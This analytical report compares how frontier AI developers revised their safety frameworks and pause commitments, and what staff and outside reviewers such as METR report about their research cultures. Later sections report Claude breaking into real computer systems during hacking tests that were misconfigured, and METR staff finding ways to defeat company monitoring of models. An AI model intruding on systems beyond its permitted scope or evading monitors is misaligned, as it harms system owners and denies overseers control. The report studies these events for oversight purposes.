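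OpenAI's restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, and its Preparedness Framework became more flexible in the same year. The framework changed six months before the restructuring was complete, which weakens the case for linking the two. In May 2026, seven months after the restructuring, OpenAI still called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

The April revision drew criticism at the time. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision followed reports of much shorter safety reviews.

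In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gave four reasons for the update. It said its models would soon be able to cause severe harm, so safeguards needed more planning. It was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. More labs were building frontier models, which made it important to share its thinking. It had also learned from a year of using the first version. OpenAI did not mention investors or the restructuring in any of these reasons. It also promised stronger requirements for reducing risk.

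OpenAI's restructuring is a poor explanation for its revision, though its plans to restructure, announced in December 2024, may still have mattered. Google DeepMind, whose ownership did not change, loosened its rules at least as much in the same year. It softened its pause commitment in February 2025 and dropped it that September.

The restructuring also had no visible effect on how much safety research OpenAI published. The Future of Life Institute counted nine relevant OpenAI papers in 2025 and five in the first five months of 2026, a rise from 0.75 to 1 a month. Google DeepMind rose from 0.75 to 1.4, and Anthropic fell from about 1.67 to 1.6. OpenAI's increase was 0.25 papers a month and the average increase across the other two companies was about 0.29, so the estimated effect of the restructuring is −0.04 papers a month, which is practically zero. However, the counts are small, and the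 institute took over the data collection from another researcher partway through 2025.

The restructuring may still have had an effect. It brought the memorandum under which OpenAI's board may consider only the mission in safety decisions, which could influence a close decision without altering the framework. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, but it started doing so after the breach at Hugging Face, so it will be hard to tell which changes come from the company's new structure.

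### xAI removes its numbers

xAI had not published a framework when it gave up its benefit-corporation status in May 2024, so there is no earlier framework to compare with later ones. It signed the Seoul commitments that same month and published a draft framework in February 2025. It then set more precise limits than most of its rivals, so giving up benefit-corporation status evidently did not stop it from adopting numerical thresholds.

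SpaceX's purchase of xAI is more informative because xAI published frameworks before and after it. In August 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. These limits were generous. If a model answered one in 20 restricted questions, and each answer was independent of the others, someone who asked 14 questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer.

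xAI (2025) kept both thresholds in its version of December 30, 2025, and adopted California's definition of a catastrophe. This lowered the minimum harm in its main definition from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In early February, Musk announced that xAI would merge with SpaceX in a combined company worth $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On June 30, xAI (2026) published a framework that omits both thresholds and the names of the tests it had used. The framework still refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but doesn't state them or give a reason for the change.

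Meta added numerical test scores for hacking in April, so removing numbers was not a general trend, which suggests that something specific to xAI was responsible. But xAI went through several changes between February and June. SpaceX went public and bought Cursor, a coding start-up, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that xAI's next model, launched on July 8, was aimed more at coding and agentic work than at consumers. Any of these could have led xAI to rewrite its framework. A company preparing to go public might also prefer not to publish a number that anyone could show it had missed.

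European law probably explains much of the new framework's structure. The framework covers four main risks (weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and cites the EU Code of Practice as the source of its terms. The Code can't easily explain the missing numbers, because it requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk. xAI may now give these levels to regulators privately.

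The new framework is stricter in some ways. In December, xAI relied on its models' basic training to refuse help with cyberattacks, because outside tests found the models less capable than a human professional. By June, it treated hacking as a core risk and had added filters and monitoring. The change fits xAI's turn to coding tools, although the Code would have required the company to cover hacking anyway.

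xAI also promised to develop or release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. Its August 2025 framework had allowed for the possibility that a model's benefits would outweigh the risks shown by a particular test. The company thus adopted a clearer rule for holding back a model while removing the numbers that would help outsiders tell whether it had followed that rule.

xAI's fall from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's index is not evidence about the missing thresholds. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and assessed the August 2025 framework, which still had them. Its reviewers criticized xAI for other things, including reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

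### Meta moves up the index and drops "Stop"

Meta is a useful comparison because its governance stayed the same while its products and the organization of its AI work changed. In 2024 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer than closed ones. In 2025 Meta combined its AI work in a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly.

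Meta's April 2026 framework covers more than the one it replaced. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta added loss of control to its list of risks and promised a report on each frontier release, open or closed. It also specified that the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves releases, which its survey answers had left unclear. In hacking tests, a model's score on simple challenges determines whether it goes on to harder ones. Meta disclosed no scores for biological and chemical weapons.

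Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index, but its grade improved only from D to D+, and both companies it overtook received lower grades than before. The new unit may have helped, since it includes a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment. Meta also had a legal reason to improve its framework, because California's law had taken effect in January.

The same revision weakened Meta's limits on dangerous models. It changed Meta's response to a critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations", and its response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

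The shift in products could explain part of this. Safeguards after release are a realistic alternative to withholding a model only if its weights are closed. Meta's new framework requires safeguards on a closed model to withstand skilled users who reach it through an interface, and those on an open model to withstand people who retrain it. But the shift cannot explain why Meta also dropped "Stop", which applied to models still in development.

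Meta therefore became more thorough and less strict in the same document. A researcher measuring the effect of Meta's new unit would find an improvement if they used the index, but a decline if they looked only at the pause commitment.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy as it grows

Anthropic keeps a public record of changes to its policy. It published the first version in September 2023 and revised it three times by May 2025. Version 3.0 followed on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic made four more revisions by July 8.

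Anthropic's early revisions tightened some rules and loosened others. In October 2024, it added a threshold for models that significantly speed up AI research, but stopped specifying its tests in advance. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to design tests for the next safety level before it had models at the current one. In May 2025, it decided that its "ASL-3" security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It first applied that standard to a model the same month.

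Anthropic explained that it left out insiders because its biological threat scenarios involve many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. This argument is sensible, but a company lowering its standards to meet a deadline might well have made the same change in the same month, so we can't tell from the date which explanation is right.

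For version 3.0, Anthropic explained at length what it had hoped its policy would do and where those hopes had failed. It had wanted firm rules to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it thinks this worked. It had also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. Its larger hope was that a model's crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together. Anthropic gave three reasons why this had not happened and why it could no longer keep the old structure:

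- **The tests were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and better models were available by the time it ended.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little support at the federal level in the United States.
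- **One company could not provide some of the safeguards.** Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state attackers, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, which would have technically kept its promises, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it chose to publish nonbinding goals and grade its own progress towards them.

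Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that safety promises from any lab are worthless.

Version 3.0 of the policy came eight months before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The company may already have been thinking about a listing, but it didn't mention one in its stated reasons, so the evidence that the listing influenced the policy is weak.

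Growth better explains some of the details. The Aston studies would predict more written procedures as an organization grows, and Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, maintains a roadmap of safety goals and commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. A company can do all of this without ever delaying a model.

Anthropic attributes one change partly to its growth. Until July 2026, its policy called for sharing complete risk reports with all regular staff. The policy now requires sharing them with at least 200 people, while everyone else receives a lightly redacted version. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September, so 200 would be fewer than 4% of staff. The restriction has a good security reason, but it also makes it harder for most employees to notice a flaw in the company's reasoning. This fits the prediction, based on Vaughan's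 work, that structural secrecy increases with size.

### Four companies weaken the same promise

The four companies with the most developed pause commitments together give clearer evidence than any one company's history. The Future of Life Institute compared old and new versions of these commitments and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned them.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
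|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2024: "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | February 2025: the response "may involve" a hold; from September 2025: no such promise |
| OpenAI | 2023: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | April 2025: "halt further development" at Critical until it specifies safeguards, but it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" |
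| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Meta | 2025: "Stop" at critical risk; "Do not release" at high risk | April 2026: "Develop with mitigations"; "Deploy with mitigations" |

OpenAI made the smallest change. Its old rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, so it could already release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. It also kept its duty to halt development at the Critical threshold, and acted on that duty in August 2026. The clause about competitors loosened its policy the most.

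The institute found no pause commitment in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, while METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted the same version among those with conditions for halting. A likely explanation is that Google DeepMind still requires an internal body to find the remaining risk acceptable before release, which implies holding back any model that fails this test. But the company decides what is acceptable when the model is ready, so the rule restrains it less than a promise tied to a threshold set in advance.

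The four companies had different forms of governance when they made these changes. Anthropic had its trust, OpenAI was still under its old nonprofit structure with capped returns for investors, and Google DeepMind and Meta had ordinary corporate structures. OpenAI and Anthropic did not keep their strict commitments despite their protection from investors, which suggests that such protection is not enough to preserve them.

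Some of the companies gave reasons that point to competition. Anthropic worries about the least careful developers setting the pace, and it also argues that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who questions the sense of making "unilateral commitments" while competitors are "blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. OpenAI's reason is in the clause itself, which applies only when a rival has released something dangerous. The institute's comparison includes no stated reason for Meta's change.

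Later statements fit this explanation. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they supported the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

All four companies loosened their promises. If each had been equally likely to tighten or loosen its promise, independently of the others, this would have happened only about 6% of the time. But they were not independent, since they made the changes over 14 months and each could read what the others had done. A company that starts with an absolute promise also has little room to make it stricter.

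The companies all faced a changing political climate as well as competition. California's law also gave them a reason to avoid firm promises, because from January 2026 large developers had to follow the frameworks they published. The law might help explain Meta's revision in April, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI had loosened their commitments before Governor Newsom signed it.

Companies further from the frontier could help separate these explanations. METR reports that in late 2025, Microsoft and G42 both had conditions for halting development and deployment. If competition to build the best model is the main cause, these two companies should be more likely to keep their conditions than the four leaders were. If politics or law is the main cause, Microsoft and G42 should loosen theirs too.

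### Were the old promises unworkable?

Anthropic's defense is that it corrected promises it had made before anyone knew how to keep them. Good evidence supports part of this. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chatbots, and it left the higher safety levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what they would require. It has also had real trouble measuring its models' abilities in biology, and a threshold is not much use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

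Ambiguous test results are a reason to change the thresholds or to act cautiously. Anthropic did act cautiously, applying stronger protections when it could not rule out that a model needed them. But ambiguity doesn't explain why its duty to pause should depend on its competitors, because a model is just as hard to measure whether or not a rival has a similar one.

The argument about impossible safeguards is weaker than it appears because it also depends on competition. If a company promises to pause until it has adequate protection and none exists, it can still keep the promise by pausing. The original commitment was meant for this situation. Pausing would be unworkable mainly because competitors would carry on.

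Anthropic could fairly reply that a promise it would certainly break is worse than a modest one it will keep, especially if other people rely on it. It also deserves credit for changing the policy openly before reaching the higher levels. However, it gave up the unconditional promise because it expected competition to make keeping it harmful, and it wrote that the situation it feared, with careful developers stopping and others racing ahead, had not yet arisen. No actual pause had yet shown whether Anthropic was right.

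In the rest of its policy, Anthropic added new thresholds and outside reviews while loosening other rules, which gives more support to the argument that it was correcting its policy as it learned. But all four companies moved in the same direction on the pause commitment. Better knowledge of the risks could have led at least one of them to make its promise stricter, so competition remains the more convincing explanation for the direction of the change.

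### Who approves the exceptions

Governance may still affect what companies put in place of a pause commitment. If a decision to go ahead at Anthropic depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Trustees who would not profit from the exception can therefore refuse it.

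OpenAI's safety committee can likewise reverse a decision to lower safeguards in response to a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found no equivalent at Google DeepMind or at Meta, whose board oversees compliance in general but has no stated power over individual models. We would expect this pattern if governance structure mattered, but two companies picked at random from the four would still have a one in six chance of being the two with special governance structures. The shared history of Anthropic and OpenAI could also explain both the structures and the checks.

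It is also unclear how independent these checks would be under pressure. Anthropic's board had to approve version 3.0 in consultation with the trust, and neither body stopped the company from dropping its unconditional promise to pause. Directors who accepted the general argument about competitors may find it hard to reject the same argument when management applies it to a particular model.

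## What staff and reviewers with inside access report

Anthropic's board and OpenAI's safety committee rely largely on staff to tell them about problems with a model. Company documents show who should receive these warnings, but not whether staff feel free to give them or what happens to those who do. Interviews, public statements by employees, and reviews by outsiders who have read internal material can provide some of this information. These sources are most useful for studying research culture, which the other kinds of evidence hardly measure.

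### Ethics staff without authority

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees generally described their colleagues as friendly and willing to help, but trouble started when an ethics recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the money and the schedule, and ethics staff usually had no power to require a change. Product teams also tended to consult ethics staff late, often after training a model, when problems were hardest to fix.

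Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, so ethics staff were under pressure to prove harm just as precisely. A former intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that leaving the platform alone would cost more money than slowing it down. He didn't think he ever saw strong enough evidence. Engineers given tools to check a model's fairness asked what score they had to reach ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), and often nobody could tell them. A capability threshold partly solves this problem because a tester no longer has to argue from scratch that a result matters.

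Frequent reorganizations also disrupted the relationships that ethics staff depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

People who objected took a personal risk. One interviewee, called Dave in the study, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one to notice a problem close to a launch, and he realized that nothing would protect him if he reported it. Several interviewees thought this pressure was greatest for people from marginalized backgrounds.

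Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found much the same in interviews with 26 professionals in the United States. The interviewees had often introduced standard documents, tools and release procedures, but these did not reliably change the products. Arguments about regulation or product quality worked best, so concerns that fitted neither tended to be neglected. Interviewees also struggled to convince others about speculative harms. This should be even harder for people who study catastrophic risks, because they cannot point to customer complaints about a catastrophe that has not happened.

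Both studies predate most of today's frontier safety teams, and neither set out to compare companies by their traits. The companies in the 2023 study had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees, so even the smallest was larger than Anthropic is now. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large companies whether they had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Six replied, and only one had. With so few answers, the true share of such managers who had heard of one could be from under 1% to 64%.

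Companies in the study differed in whether they required an assessment at the start of a project, a difference relevant to the five traits. A small minority of interviewees described such assessments, which could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval, and they usually liked them. Theories of organization suggest that growth brings more formal rules, and these interviews suggest that such rules can protect staff by making it part of their job to raise concerns, so that doing so no longer takes courage.

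### Why people left OpenAI

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In 2023, OpenAI had promised that over four years it would devote to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported after Leike's departure that the team had never received it.

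Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that it was fine if meeting the company's safety standard delayed releases. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, less than two weeks after he resigned. But his complaint about computing power is more specific than most, and OpenAI could have refuted it by publishing the amount his team received.

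Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, gave a milder account when he left in October 2024. He wrote in a public essay that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and he didn't think the company's leaders would find this controversial. He left mainly because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and he described OpenAI as an exciting place for many kinds of work. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision and was grateful for his contributions.

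Publishing research became an issue again in 2025. Wired reported in December that Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had left after telling colleagues that the economic research team was becoming an advocacy arm of the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution and people expected it to take responsibility for the effects of the technology it released. The dispute was about jobs rather than catastrophes, but it is direct evidence about research culture, because Kwon was describing a company that no longer sees itself mainly as a research lab.

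### Complaints at Anthropic and xAI

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a letter on X that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been in charge of all its safeguards. Sharma gave no example of a decision he thought wrong, and he also worried about several global crises besides AI. His letter is evidence that a senior researcher felt pressure, but it doesn't describe how that pressure affected any model.

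Former xAI employees gave much harsher accounts that month. They told The Verge anonymously that the company had practically no safety work left, and one said that Musk wanted its chatbot to be less restrained. Musk said that safety is everyone's job at xAI, and he dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to calm outsiders.

Musk's argument resembles Meyer and Rowan's point that organizations create some structures mainly for appearance. Ali and colleagues' interviews give a reason to doubt his solution, because when nobody was formally responsible for ethics, the work depended on individuals willing to take the risk. The anonymous accounts are weak evidence by themselves, since readers can't check who the speakers were or why they left. They are more believable because the Future of Life Institute, using other evidence, also found no sign of a meaningful safety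 team at xAI.

### Staff who speak well of their companies

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding tools, published a largely favorable account in July 2025, a few weeks after leaving. He wrote that more people worked on safety than the company's critics had led him to expect. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less of it dealt with AI systems that seek power. He also thought OpenAI should publish more of this work. His account is compatible with Leike's, because a company can hire many people to make its current products safer while giving less to research on future dangers, which was Leike's subject.

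Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, published a version of an internal document while working there. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he writes that he considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. The people he thanks for comments and discussion include Leike and Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who was then Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This suggests that a researcher at Anthropic could tell someone who helped decide on releases, and then the public, that the company had not solved its central problem. It doesn't show that the warning changed a release.

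Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company in October 2026 after Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticized its record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favor, including its support for SB 53, its strict biological filters and the delayed release of Mythos. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

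Costly decisions are better evidence of concern than statements are, because a company that cares only about profit has less reason to make such decisions. But Amodei chose which decisions to list, and Mowshowitz believes that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

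People who leave a company unhappy have more reason to write about it than those who stay or leave for a better job. Current employees have reason to avoid criticizing it, because they usually own shares and need their managers' goodwill. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously.

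The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels fail. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

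A month earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticize the company and risking shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who signed the open letter, had refused to make the promise, believing he was giving up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed that the clause existed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released former staff from these promises.

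Critical accounts of OpenAI from before May 2024 are therefore likely to understate how many former employees had concerns. The increase in such accounts afterwards may partly reflect former employees being freer to speak, so it is poor evidence that the culture suddenly got worse. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, one of its co-founders said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. A founding commitment to safety evidently did not prevent either company from adopting ordinary corporate secrecy.

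Anthropic's stock-market listing may discourage employees from criticizing the company, because they can now see how a damaging story affects the value of their shares. But employees who have sold their shares have less to lose by speaking out.

Openness can also make a company with a good culture look worse than a secretive one with a bad culture. Suppose 5% of the staff at an open company have serious concerns and one in five of them speaks publicly. At a secretive company, 20% have such concerns but only one in 50 of them speaks publicly. If each company employs 1,000 people, the public will hear ten complaints from the open company and four from the secretive one. Researchers who count resignations and open letters would wrongly rank the secretive company higher.

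A company's whistleblowing policy helps show how much to infer from a lack of reported incidents. Three of the four governance indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. So do 16 of the institute's 34 survey questions. The institute found no clear reporting channel at Z.ai, and urged both Z.ai and Alibaba to create and publicize a policy. It also noted no reported incidents at Z.ai, but this offers little reassurance if staff have nowhere to report them.

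Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement despite having a reasonable written policy, and the institute also criticized it for suppressing dissent in other ways. In the best-known case, Meta obtained an arbitrator's order in March 2025 that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir, which Meta called false and defamatory. Her memoir is about Facebook rather than frontier models, but an AI researcher at Meta who was thinking of speaking out would probably still take note of her case.

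OpenAI, by contrast, published its full whistleblowing policy after the scandal over its exit agreements. It was the only company to have done so by the July 2025 edition of the institute's index. Press coverage therefore seems to explain this improvement better than any of the five traits does.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to offer staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. It also forbids retaliation against employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic risk. This protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team may not have it. The law does little to protect people who take a concern to a newspaper. Its requirements should make official channels more alike across companies, so differences in how staff use them will be more informative than differences in written policies.

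### What METR read that the public could not

Outside reviewers avoid some of these problems because they own no shares in the company and are not leaving a job in anger. Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests.

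Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing, and unlikely to be severely misaligned. It also argues that if the models did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent it, although the company called prevention only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment was both unknown and pervasive. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, one of the models whose safety was in question, so an outside opinion was especially important.

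In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

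METR and Anthropic could agree about the size of the risk today and still disagree greatly about the next model. A simple formula shows why:

risk = chance the model is able × chance it is inclined × chance nobody stops it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company puts these chances at 2%, 5% and 30%, for a risk of 0.03%. A reviewer who trusts the alignment training and monitoring less might put them at 2%, 30% and 60%, for a risk of 0.36%. Both could reasonably call their estimates low. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the company's estimate rises to 0.75% and the reviewer's to 9%.

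Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not find anything Anthropic had missed or left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. This makes the review's criticism more credible.

In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR. The exercises are too different for their results to show which company monitors its models better.

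METR's other reviews of Anthropic were mixed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic later raised its rating for that risk to "low". It may have done so because of the review, because its models had improved, or both.

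The public and private versions of the August report also gave different impressions of automated research. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both versions may be accurate, but Anthropic had set its threshold at roughly a factor of two, and only the private version made clear how close to it the company thought it might be.

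METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could therefore publish its main conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions make the assessment hard for anyone else to check, particularly because METR considered much of the hidden evidence open to several interpretations.

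### A hacking incident that Anthropic had missed

Giving outsiders access can uncover problems before the outsiders have read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

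Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, and found no other incident as serious.

Anthropic searched more widely only after it had told the public about three incidents, so its first disclosure was sincere but incomplete. Calvin's criticisms of the company include a letter to Congress that blamed such incidents on the misconfiguration and not on misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. In this episode, Anthropic was quick to find a reassuring explanation but also willing to keep looking and publish what it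 found, and a framework would not reveal either habit.

Only some companies allow this kind of scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, based on a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has published no comparable review of xAI, whose former staff made the most serious complaints. The public therefore knows most about the weaknesses of companies that give reviewers access, and the same bias affects staff accounts.

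### How growth can change a research culture

Staff and reviewers describe things that documents leave out, such as whether a safety team receives the computing power its company promised and whether a researcher can disagree in writing with the people who approve releases. Their accounts also help explain how a company's culture can change while its founders and stated mission stay the same.

Growth may contribute more to such a change than the departure of worried employees, which is the more obvious explanation. French-Owen wrote that OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year he was there. Suppose that 300 of a lab's first 1,000 employees care mainly about safety, and that one in ten of the people it hires later does. If nobody leaves while the lab grows to 3,000, their share falls from 30% to about 17%. If 60 of the original 300 resign and the lab replaces them,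 the share falls to about 15%, so growth still accounts for most of the decline.

Stinchcombe's theory of founding conditions would therefore need to be qualified for AI developers, because a founding culture should last longer where the company grows slowly or selects new staff for their concern about safety. The effects of size and research culture are also hard to separate, since the labs that began with safety research have grown very quickly. Most of Anthropic's employees joined after it had written its early policies. An anonymous survey with the same questions for staff who joined before and after that growth, such as whether they would report a concern that could delay a launch, would show much more about the company's culture than another resignation letter.

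## Which processes spread between companies and which do not

Companies can copy a rule or a test from one another's frameworks, but a research culture is hard to copy. If a practice appears at companies as different as Anthropic, Amazon and G42, it cannot depend on a trait that only one of them has. Traits could still affect which companies adopt a practice first and how fully they adopt it.

### Who adopted what, and when

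The table lists when early and later adopters first used each of four practices publicly. A company that tested models privately may have started earlier.

| Practice | Early adopters | Later adopters | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023; OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024; 12 companies in all by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework by then |
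| System card | OpenAI, April 2022 for an image generator and March 2023 for GPT-4 | Anthropic, July 2023; xAI, August 2025 | Few Chinese releases have a published safety result |
| Outside tests for dangerous abilities before release | OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2023 | Google DeepMind and Meta, both by 2026 | Z.ai reported none for GLM-5 |
| Payments for defeating a model's safeguards | Anthropic, August 2024 | OpenAI, July 2025 | xAI pays only for ordinary security flaws |

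The first three of the 12 companies to publish a framework were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all began with AI research. Only four of the 12 companies did. If the order had been random, the chance that the first three would all come from those four is 4 in 220, or about 2%. But these three companies also had the most capable models, and therefore the most immediate use for thresholds, so the order of adoption doesn't show whether they went first for that reason or because of their research culture.

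Most of the others followed because of a deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in February 2025, the month by which the Seoul signatories had promised to have one. These four companies differ in ownership and products, and had shown little sign of acting together before. The Seoul commitment therefore seems to explain this second group of frameworks better than any of the five traits does, although Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise and missed the deadline.

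Payments for defeating safeguards have spread less, perhaps partly because companies release their models in different ways. A company that serves a model through its own interface can fix a weakness the day after someone reports it, but one that has released the weights can fix the weakness only in its next model.

Adoption dates also overlook practices that companies later drop, as they seem to have done with human uplift trials.

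### Good provisions that nobody copies

SaferAI's assessment can be used to measure how much companies could still borrow from one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get if it adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks.

| Category | Peer ceiling | Median company | Median as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
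| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 27% |
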